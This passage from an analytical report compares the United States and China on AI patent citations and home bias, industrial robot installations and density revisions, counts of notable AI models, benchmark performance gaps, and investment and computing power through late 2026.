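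But the remark probably swaps the two countries. According to *Owning the Intelligence*, Chinese patents cited American AI patents 137,950 times, while American patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. The paper covers one year less than the 2026 Index and locates patents by applicant instead of by patent office, but neither difference is likely to reverse a ratio of 5 to 1. Stanford HAI's chart has the citing countries on the left and the cited countries on the right, so it would be easy to read backwards.

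About 17% of the references in Chinese patents are to American patents, but only 3% of those in American patents are to Chinese ones, even though China had nearly three times as many AI patents available to cite. These percentages are stronger evidence of American influence than the 51.9% share of citations, partly because they don't depend on the length of the reference lists.

### Home bias in patent citations

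Only China and the United States, the two largest of the five economies in the table, received most of their patent citations from home, although Stanford HAI warns that this strong home bias exists "across all countries". China accounted for 93% of citations to Chinese patents, and the United States for 73% of citations to American patents. The share was about 40% for Japan and South Korea and only 16% for the European Union. European patents cited American ones almost three times as often as they cited European ones.

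Some of this is due to size, because a country whose patents contain more references will supply more of every country's citations. American patents contain 45% of the references in the table and Chinese patents contain 38%. Subtracting these from the home shares gives a home bias of 28 percentage points for the United States and 55 for China. Qiu and colleagues also found a larger home bias for China than for the United States in scientific papers. Leaving out all domestic citations would increase the American lead.

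Stanford HAI refers to three studies of home bias. In the oldest, from 1993, Jaffe and colleagues matched citing patents with other patents from the same field and period. The citing patents were more likely than the matched patents to come from the same country, state and city as the patents cited, so geographic clustering of industries did not fully explain the pattern.

*The Percolation of Knowledge across Space* (Cotterlaz and Guillouzouic, 2025) examines how citations decline with distance. This effect weakened over time outside East Asia, but the rise of East Asian economies, where it is especially strong, offset the change.

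The third study suggests that legal rules don't fully explain home bias. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025) collected the references in the main text of patents, which are more likely to come from the inventors than those listed on the front page. The in-text references were even more concentrated among nearby inventors. Inventors seem to draw more on nearby work, so some domestic citations reflect real influence.

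*Owning the Intelligence* finds that Chinese and American AI patents are spread across technical fields in much the same way, with an overlap of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that Chinese inventors are more likely to cite each other because of language, familiarity and professional networks than because they work on different problems from Americans.

### Do citations measure quality?

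Even a perfectly fair count of citations would show only one aspect of a patent's quality. Higham and colleagues compared four common indicators:

- how the owner's share price moved when the office granted the patent
- whether the owner kept paying to renew it for the full term
- how many citations it received from later applicants
- how many citations it received from later examiners

They compared patents that scored highly on one indicator, such as the top 10% by citations, with similar patents that did not, and checked whether the high-scoring patents also did better on the other indicators. They made these comparisons within each of 249 USPTO examining units, which each specialise in a narrow set of technologies.

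The two kinds of citations were most closely related to each other. Renewal had a small positive relationship with all the other indicators, but the share-price measure had almost none with citations. Higham and colleagues conclude that no single measure of patent quality is best, and that the right one depends on the question and the technology.

Fang and colleagues used share prices to estimate the value of Chinese AI patents and found it was high. This is consistent with the patents receiving few citations, because an invention can make money for its owner without influencing later inventors.

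Citations are also an imperfect record of what inventors knew. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019) found that only 24% of the references to academic articles on patents' front pages also appeared in the patents' text. They attribute the difference to legal rules about what applicants must cite. Their results suggest that references in the text are a better measure of where inventors get their ideas than those on the front page.

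### Fairer comparisons

A fair test of influence should allow for both reference lists and home bias. The figures below, calculated from *Owning the Intelligence*, show how much the choice of method matters:

| Citations per AI patent, 2010–23 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 14.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Adjusted for reference lists | 16.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 to 1 |
| From Japan, the EU and South Korea only | 1.80 | 0.08 | 23 to 1 |

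The second row covers citations among the five economies, with every reference from a Chinese patent multiplied by 3.2 so that China makes as many references per AI patent as the United States. This reduces the American advantage by more than half. The adjustment probably goes too far, because most of the added citations are from Chinese patents to other Chinese patents, which increases the effect of China's home bias.

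The third row avoids home bias by counting only citations from third countries, and the American advantage becomes much larger. Patent age explains little of it, because leaving out all patents granted in 2023 while keeping all the citations still gives a ratio of about 18 to 1. The number of patents also explains little. The paper estimates that 1% more AI patents in a country goes with only about 0.7% more citations across borders, so countries with more patents tend to receive fewer citations per patent. At that rate, China's larger number of patents would by itself make its average about a quarter lower than the American one.

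However, the test is not entirely neutral. The paper counts citations by patent family, so a Samsung invention patented in both South Korea and the United States can include references from the American filing. American disclosure rules and examiners may therefore influence citations that appear to come from South Korea. Chinese applicants also file few patents abroad, which makes their inventions harder for foreign companies and examiners to find, so the ratio of 23 to 1 partly reflects how visible the patents are outside China.

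A more precise test would compare patents published in the same year and give less weight to citations from offices where reference lists are long. That weight has to be based on the citing patent's office. Dividing each patent's citations by the average for its own office would give every office an average of 1, removing the difference between countries that the test is meant to measure.

Another option is to count only citations added by examiners, since these do not depend on the applicant's duty to disclose. Higham and colleagues' results suggest that this would often pick out the same American patents, because those with many citations from applicants usually have many from examiners too, but it might still change the comparison between countries. It would not remove home bias, since examiners may find it easier to search patents in their own language. Neither Stanford HAI nor *Owning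 the Intelligence* separates the two kinds of citations.

Companies also cite their own earlier patents. Higham and colleagues removed these self-citations, which made up 10% of the citations in the data they used. Stanford HAI does not mention removing them. Self-citation could matter more for the United States, where large companies hold many of the AI patents. IBM received 9,138 between 2010 and 2023, about one in nine of the American total and twice as many as Tencent, the leading Chinese applicant.

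## Industrial robot installations

China's lead over the United States is even wider in industrial robots than in AI patents. Stanford HAI reports that factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 295,000 of them in China. China's share was 54.4%, up from 51.1% in 2023 and 20.8% in 2013. Japan installed 44,500 and the United States 34,200, so China installed nearly nine times as many as the United States.

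China's lead in industrial robot installations grew in 2025. But the country has fewer robots per factory worker than South Korea, Germany, Japan or the United States, and most industrial robots probably repeat programmed movements without using AI.

### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR defines industrial robots as reprogrammable, multipurpose machines that move along at least three axes, which leaves out much factory automation. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's annual statistical report (Müller, 2025), excludes automated storage systems and machines built only to load a particular machine tool or place parts on circuit boards. It also excludes conveyors and knitting machines because they can't be reprogrammed for other tasks.

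The IFR classes the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses as service robots, which it counts separately from industrial robots. If such a robot has an arm, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot. The industrial total also includes some arms that work outside factories, such as robot bartenders, because they have the same mechanical design as factory robots.

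### How the IFR collects its data

Most major robot makers tell the IFR how many robots they installed in each country, in which industries and for which tasks. Reporting is mandatory for IFR members and voluntary for other companies. National robotics associations provide further figures, which the IFR uses to check the companies' data and fill gaps. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, report that the data cover more than 90% of the world market.

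For legal reasons, the Chinese Robot Industry Alliance can report only its own members' sales. The count omits robots from any small Chinese company that neither belongs to the alliance nor reports to the IFR, so China's total may be slightly low.

The IFR's count could also err in the other direction, because the IFR accepts figures for robots shipped in place of robots installed. Suppose a Japanese company ships 50 robot arms to an engineering firm in Shanghai in December. The firm builds them into a production line and sends it to a factory in Vietnam the following spring. If the Japanese company doesn't know this, the IFR counts the 50 robots in China, and in the wrong year. It is unclear how often this happens.

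Each robot also counts as one unit whatever its size or quality, as Jurkat and colleagues point out. A small arm that sorts phone parts therefore adds as much to a country's total as one that lifts car bodies.

### Installations, operational stock and density

Installations are the robots newly put to work in a year, and the operational stock is the number in use at the end of that year. For most countries, the IFR estimates the stock by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years. Japan is an exception because its robotics association reports a figure for the stock.

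The world's stock of industrial robots grew from 4,282,000 in 2023 to 4,664,000 in 2024, an increase of 382,000. Since factories installed 542,000 robots that year, the IFR must have removed about 160,000 from its estimate. Most of these were robots from 2012 that had reached the 12-year limit, whether or not they were still working.

The true lifespan of industrial robots is uncertain. According to Müller, a study in 2000 suggested an average closer to 15 years, but some of today's low-cost robots probably last less than five.

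China had 2,027,000 robots in use in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), about 4.5 times as many as Japan. China installed about 1.1 million robots from 2021 to 2024, based on figures from the consultancy Sinolytics and Stanford HAI. Even if Chinese robots lasted only four years, China would still rank first, with about two and a half times Japan's stock.

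Robot density adjusts the stock for the size of a country's manufacturing workforce:

Robot density = operational stock ÷ manufacturing employees × 10,000

A country with 50,000 robots and 2 million manufacturing employees has a density of 250.

### What changed in 2025

The IFR published *World Robotics 2026*, with data for 2025, five months after the AI Index came out. The table's 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI, and its 2025 figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the IFR's press release for the new report.

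| Robots installed | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 34,200 | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 27,000 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| World | 542,000 | over 600,000 | +11% |

China's share of the world total rose to 59%, and the United States overtook Japan for second place. China installed 9.2 times as many robots as the United States, up from 8.6 times in 2024.

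China also accounted for essentially all of the world's growth. Other countries together installed about 247,000 robots in each year, as gains in the United States, India and Brazil made up for losses elsewhere. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell by 11%. In 2024, installations outside China had fallen by about 7%.

Installations in China grew faster in 2025 than the industry had expected. The IFR (2025) had seen potential for growth of about 10% a year until 2028, half the rate China achieved in 2025. It now expects growth in China to average 5–10% a year until 2029, and 806,000 installations worldwide in that year.

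### The revision of China's robot density

China ranks first in installations but only 22nd in robot density:

| | Rank by installations, 2024 | Density in 2023, as first published | Density in 2024 | Rank by density, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 470 | 166 | 22 |
| Japan | 2 | 419 | 446 | 4 |
| United States | 3 | 295 | 307 | 8 |
| South Korea | 4 | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1 |
| Germany | 5 | 429 | 449 | 3 |

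China's robot density appears to fall by two-thirds in a year because the IFR recalculated it in April 2026 with updated employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. By the new method, density rose 17% in 2024, which implies a corrected figure of about 142 for 2023. The revision also lowered the world average from 162 to 132, because so many of the world's factory workers are Chinese.

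The old figure attracted a lot of attention. The IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* reported a result that the revision has since reversed.

In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the newsletter writer ameliakmichael had already identified the likely mistake, which is that the IFR left out many manufacturing workers when it calculated China's robot density. The IFR's estimates for 2023, 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers, imply a workforce of about 37 million. The China Statistical Yearbook lists a similar number of manufacturing employees, 35.8 million, for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private and rural companies. A national census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed workers. Our World in Data confirms that the IFR took its Chinese employment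 data from the yearbook.

Using the 105 million employees, ameliakmichael calculated a density of 167 for 2023, and later noted that this was close to the IFR's new figure of 166. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had about 15% more robots. A density of 166 with 2,027,000 robots implies about 122 million workers, so the IFR seems to have included the self-employed. Without them, China's density in 2024 would be about 193, still well below the American level.

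South Korea's published robot density also rose by 21% in one year, although its installations have been steady since 2019. A revision probably contributed to this too. Müller notes that employment data arrive late, so the IFR often has to correct its density figures.

Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who welcomed the correction as better data and expected it to change how people discuss China as a robot power. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, predicted that China would climb the ranking quickly. If density keeps growing at the 2024 rates of 17% in China and 4% in the United States, China will pass the United States in about five years.

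### A workforce nine times as large

The simplest explanation for China's lead over the United States in robot installations is that China has far more factory workers. The IFR's figures imply about 122 million in China and 12.9 million in the United States, a ratio of 9.5 to 1. The ratio for installations was 8.6 to 1 in 2024 and 9.2 to 1 in 2025.

Dividing installations by these workforces gives the number of new robots for every 10,000 workers:

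| New robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24 | 29 |
| United States | 27 | 30 |
| Japan | 44 | 36 |

These rates are approximate because the American workforce figure is from 2023 and the other two are from 2024. Excluding China's self-employed workers raises its rates to 28 and 34, slightly above the American ones. Either way, the two countries are adding robots at a similar pace relative to their workforces.

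China's size cannot explain the growth in its robot installations, because its manufacturing workforce was already huge in 2013, when the country installed only a fifth of the world's new robots.

### Electronics, cars and machinery

China's factories are concentrated in industries that use many robots. Electronics companies installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers and their suppliers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together, these industries made up 72% of installations in China. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China accounts for 64% of the electronics industry's robot installations worldwide.

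South Korea's record robot density has a similar cause, since its electronics and car industries buy the most robots. A country that mostly made clothing or furniture would probably have far fewer robots, even with the same number of workers.

The same three industries also account for China's growth in 2025. Installations rose by 16% in electronics (about 13,000 more robots than in 2024), 38% in the car industry (about 22,000 more) and 44% in metal and machinery (about 24,000 more). Together, these increases equal the national increase of 59,000, so all other Chinese industries combined installed about 100,000 robots each year.

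### Wages and an ageing workforce

Robots become more attractive as labour gets more expensive or harder to find. If a welding station cost 300,000 yuan and did the work of two people who each cost the company 50,000 yuan a year, it would pay for itself in three years. If the annual cost per worker rose to 75,000 yuan, it would take two.

Differences in robot density between countries fit this pattern, since South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States all have higher wages than China. The IFR expects China's ageing population and the resulting labour shortages to keep increasing demand for robots, but doesn't estimate how much they have contributed so far.

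An ageing population alone does not guarantee growth in robot installations. Japan's population is older than China's, yet its installations fell by 4% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. One reason may be that many Japanese factories automated long ago. Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that robot markets with high density tend to grow more slowly than those with low density. Before the revision, China seemed to be an exception, with both high density and rapid growth, but the corrected figures make it look more like a country that is catching up.

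### Industrial policy

IFR president Jane Heffner said in September 2026 that China's success in modernising its industry was based on the national robotics strategy its government began ten years earlier. The latest Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also gives robots a central role in industry. Thousands of regional and industry plans now have to follow its goals, according to the IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*.

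The timing is consistent with this explanation, since China's share of installations rose from a fifth to more than half between 2013 and 2021. But electronics and car production could have driven the rise without a strategy, and the IFR doesn't estimate what would have happened without one. The IFR also represents robot makers, who benefit when governments support their industry. In the United States, A3 is using the density ranking to argue for a national robotics strategy.

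The similar rates of installation in China and the United States can support either side. The United States adds robots about as fast as China for its size without a national robotics strategy. But lower wages should give Chinese companies less reason to buy robots, so policy may be one reason they keep pace with American companies.

The effect of subsidies is especially hard to judge because the IFR does not publish subsidy amounts. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $912 billion into companies in all industries between 2000 and 2023, but does not say how much went to robot makers or their customers.

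### The rise of Chinese robot makers

Chinese companies supplied about 30% of the robots installed in China in 2020, 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. Their 2024 share was highest in metal and machinery, at 85%, compared with 59% in electronics.

Chinese makers' share of robot sales in China slipped to 55% in 2025. They sold 195,000 robots at home, 15% more than the year before, but foreign suppliers' sales recovered faster, growing by 27% to about 159,000. The car industry installed about 22,000 more robots than in 2024, while foreign suppliers sold about 34,000 more, so they must have gained customers in other industries too.

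Local suppliers may have encouraged automation by making robots cheaper, but Jurkat and colleagues cite an IFR estimate that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of a complete system. In the welding station example, the robot would cost 100,000 of the 300,000 yuan, so a 30% discount on it would lower the total cost by only 10% and shorten the payback period from three years to 2.7.

China's lead in installations is thus a lead in using robots, and only partly in making them. Counting only the 195,000 robots that Chinese companies sold at home, China would still have installed about five times as many as the United States did from all suppliers.

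### How many of these robots use AI

According to Müller, "automatically controlled" in the IFR's definition means that the robot's control system follows a task program, a set of instructions for a particular job. An engineer might program an arm to weld one point on a car door, then the next, and return to the start. The arm repeats this sequence for every door without needing a camera or learning from its mistakes.

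Other robots do use machine learning. An arm that picks mixed parts out of a bin may have a camera and a vision model trained to recognise each part and choose where to grip it. The IFR counts this arm and the welding arm as one industrial robot each.

The IFR classifies robots by mechanical structure, customer industry and task. It has no category for machine learning, so its statistics cannot show what proportion of robots use AI, in China or elsewhere. Even the quality inspection category includes robots with conventional sensors as well as those with trained vision models.

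Takayuki Ito, then president of the IFR, said in May 2026 that China was moving from traditional automation towards intelligent robots that incorporate AI, which suggests that the proportion of its robots using AI has been low. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* likewise describes robots that can work independently in complex environments as still in development. China was installing more than half of the world's new robots by 2021, before the boom in generative AI, so recent advances in AI cannot have created its lead.

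Stanford HAI also reports the share of installed robots that are collaborative, meaning designed to work alongside people. This is not a measure of AI either, since a collaborative robot can follow a fixed program. Stanford HAI gives the share for 2024 as 13.6%, but its chart shows 65,000 collaborative robots out of 542,000 installed, or 12%. The 13.6% figure comes from dividing by the 477,000 traditional robots instead of the total.

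AI may have more influence on future installations. The IFR expects AI and better sensors to let robots do more tasks, and it expects easier programming to make them cheaper to set up. Small factories that often change products could benefit the most because they have to reprogram their robots more often. Installation counts would still not show how many of the new robots used AI.

Humanoid robots depend more on AI, but there are still few of them. Interact Analysis estimates that companies produced more than 20,000 in 2025, mostly in China, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024 (Inside Logistics, *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*). Only about 10% were doing practical work, while most of the others were used for research, data collection or entertainment. All About Industries reports that the research firm Omdia counted 13,317 deliveries worldwide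 in 2025, and that the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree delivered 5,168 and 4,200. That worldwide total is less than 4% of the number of industrial robots China installed that year. The IFR (2026) now collects data on humanoids in a separate survey.

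## The United States' lead in notable AI models

The United States released about 1.7 notable AI models for every Chinese one in 2025. The April version of Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and the revised version lists 59 and 35. Articles from April, such as one in Fortune (2026), give the older American figure, while Stanford HAI's website now gives both revised figures.

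These totals are weak evidence of which country has the best models. The United States also led on performance tests in December 2026, by about three months on one index and probably by more on harder tests.

### How Epoch AI picks notable models

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models and marks about 30% of them as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

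- It was the best in the world at a task of real interest, usually as measured by a recognised benchmark (a standard test for AI models).
- Its training cost more than $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher.
- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was an important step in the history of AI.
- Epoch's staff consider it just as notable for another reason, such as unusually good performance for its price.

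Epoch AI sets the citation threshold at 1,000 on another page. The difference probably has little effect on the 2025 count, since new models have had little time to accumulate that many citations.

Epoch runs an automated search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. They aim to list the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

Stanford HAI says it credits a model to every country where an author of the accompanying paper works, so a joint model can count twice. Epoch AI's *Records* instead gives the country of the organisation that developed the model. The counts seem to follow Epoch's rule in practice, since Britain has only one notable model in total, although Google released 14 in 2025 and its AI lab DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

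### Why the revision changed little

The two editions use snapshots of Epoch's database taken ten weeks apart:

| Notable models released in 2025 | April edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of snapshot | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| World total | 95 | 102 |
| American models per Chinese model | 1.67 | 1.69 |

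The American count rose by 18% and the Chinese count by 17%, so the ratio barely moved.

Newly found models cannot explain most of the increase, because the world total grew by only seven while the credits in the country chart grew by 18, from 89 to 107. Epoch or Stanford HAI probably also assigned countries to models already on the list, or credited a second country for some of them.

The revised text still says that releases fell in every major region in 2025. That was consistent with the April edition, in which the world total fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with the new total of 102.

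### What a hand-picked list may miss

Chinese models may be harder for Epoch to notice. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that dozens of Chinese companies, including Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and StepFun, build competitive models and that many of their releases surprise Western observers. None of these four is among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, so each had at most one notable model that year. Either their models fell short of the criteria or Epoch overlooked some of them.

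The cost criterion also favours expensive training. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million, a new one would need to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost alone. If a Chinese company trained a similar model for $4 million, that model would have to meet another criterion.

Epoch AI used its full database to study computing power in China because Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically". That could mean that Chinese models were weaker, that the notability criteria suit them badly, or both.

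However, missing models are unlikely to reverse the ranking. For China to draw level, Epoch would need to have missed 24 notable Chinese models, about 40% of the true total, and no American ones.

The count also favors companies that release many models. OpenAI had 20 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, yet an Anthropic model led the performance ranking in March 2026.

### What the 2.7% gap means

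The Index's claim that the performance gap "has effectively closed" rests on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese rating, but that percentage has no useful meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, uses only the difference in points to calculate an expected win rate. For the American model this is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 85%.

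Stanford HAI warns that voters may prefer an answer for its style or length even when it is wrong. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who found that companies can improve their ratings by adapting models to Arena. A small gap in Arena ratings is good evidence that people like the two models' answers about equally, but weaker evidence that the models are equally capable of difficult work.

### American and Chinese models in late 2026

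The research company Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that combine several tests. Its Progress Index compares models over time on a fixed scale, while it updates the tests in its Intelligence Index as models improve. The American lead looks very different on the two:

| | Top American model | Top Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0: 1,464 | 2.7% |
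| Progress Index, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 9% |
| Intelligence Index, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 38% |

The last two rows compare the same two models, so the percentages depend mostly on the choice of tests and scale. Other reported percentages are just as hard to compare. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

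Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December, 93 days had passed since an American model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private.

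Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

The disagreement may come partly from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises its score without making it generally more capable.

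This could also explain a sudden drop in Kimi's ranking. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions to its Intelligence Index. According to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the previous version to 12th on the new one, although it had not become worse, and no Chinese model remained in the top ten. 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, considers the new tests fairer because they are closer to the long, complex tasks that people now give to AI agents.

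### Why leading in research does not mean leading in models

Companies released 93 of the 102 notable AI models in 2025, or 91%, and universities released two on their own. Universities write most AI papers, however. In 2024 they wrote 68.1% of those with a known affiliation, compared with 11.5% for companies.

As a result, a region's number of papers is a poor guide to its number of models. The paper counts below are minimums, because many papers have no known country:

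| | AI papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 45,800 | 35 | 0.8 |
| United States | 18,800 | 59 | 3.1 |
| Europe | 28,500 | 2 | 0.07 |

Citations do not predict models much better, since Europe receives nearly as many as China and far more than the United States.

The five organisations with the largest number of notable models in 2025 were OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI. Of these, only Google also appears in Stanford HAI's chart of 15 leading contributors to each year's 100 most-cited papers.

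The number of those papers written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, but the drop overstates their retreat because joint papers with universities are counted separately. Companies still contribute to influential research, but increasingly with academics. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five.

Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they used or how long training took. Counts of papers and patents therefore miss some of the most valuable American research.

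### Money and computing power

A research group can write a good paper with a few computers, but training a leading model takes many specialised chips. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count doesn't reflect their size. It also finds that American models are trained with more computing power than Chinese ones. This is partly an estimate, because American companies have stopped reporting their figures.

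American companies also have far more private money. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out state funds, so the real gap is smaller. Chinese government funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, or about $38 billion a year. Even if an average year's state money had all gone to AI, the American total would still be more than five times China's private and state investment combined. State funds may now invest more than that average, and governments can also help companies in other ways, such as with cheap loans.

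American export controls add to the difference by limiting China's access to the most advanced chips. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies have responded by developing dozens of open models with "good enough" technology. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese developers as more efficient and American ones as more willing to pay for performance.

Chinese companies may be finding ways around the chip shortage. The food delivery company Meituan trained its model LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul reports that the model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the month it was released. This shows that a popular model can be trained on Chinese chips, but popularity on a marketplace may be due as much to a low price as to quality.

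### Could a broad base matter more in the long run?

Some people think the best model gives a country only a temporary advantage, because competitors catch up within months. On this view, a country gains more in the long run from broad research, a large supply of trained people and wide use of AI across its economy. Gul makes part of this argument, saying that the failure of one or two companies would harm China less than the United States, because three companies dominate the American frontier while China has dozens of capable developers and puts more emphasis on practical uses.

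China's progress since 2023 supports this view. The gap on Arena shrank from more than 300 points in May 2023 to five in February 2025, even though American companies had more money and better chips. Chinese universities contributed directly. Tsinghua University has produced 26 notable models since 2014, as many as Stanford and more than any other university, and the AI company Z.ai began there. But Europe, with only two notable models, shows that a strong research base is not enough without companies that can pay for training.

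Stanford HAI reports the number of AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, but China is not among them. The United States has 220,520, more than four times as many as India, which ranks second. However, the United States' net gain from migration has fallen by 92% since its peak in 2022. If American companies depend on foreign researchers, this could weaken their lead in a few years, though it has not visibly done so yet.

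China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but most of these probably do not use AI, so driverless taxis are a more direct test of AI adoption. The Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before. The American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week, or about 23 million a year at that rate.

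Open-weight models may help China more, since companies anywhere can use and adapt them. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December, about three months behind Kimi. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on the Intelligence Index. That comparison predates the harder tests, on which Kimi is 18 points behind.

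American open-source AI projects still attract more attention than Chinese ones. They have 30 million stars (the equivalent of bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 9 million for Chinese projects. These figures understate China's activity because many Chinese developers use domestic sites that Stanford HAI does not count.

A small lead in models is harder to keep when others can easily copy them. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. 祁 argues that American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own chips, data and methods. 祁 also expects AI to become more useful for building new models. If so, the companies with the best models could improve them fastest, and a three-month lead could grow.

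The release dates so far show little sign of this. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models at its release in January 2025. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026.
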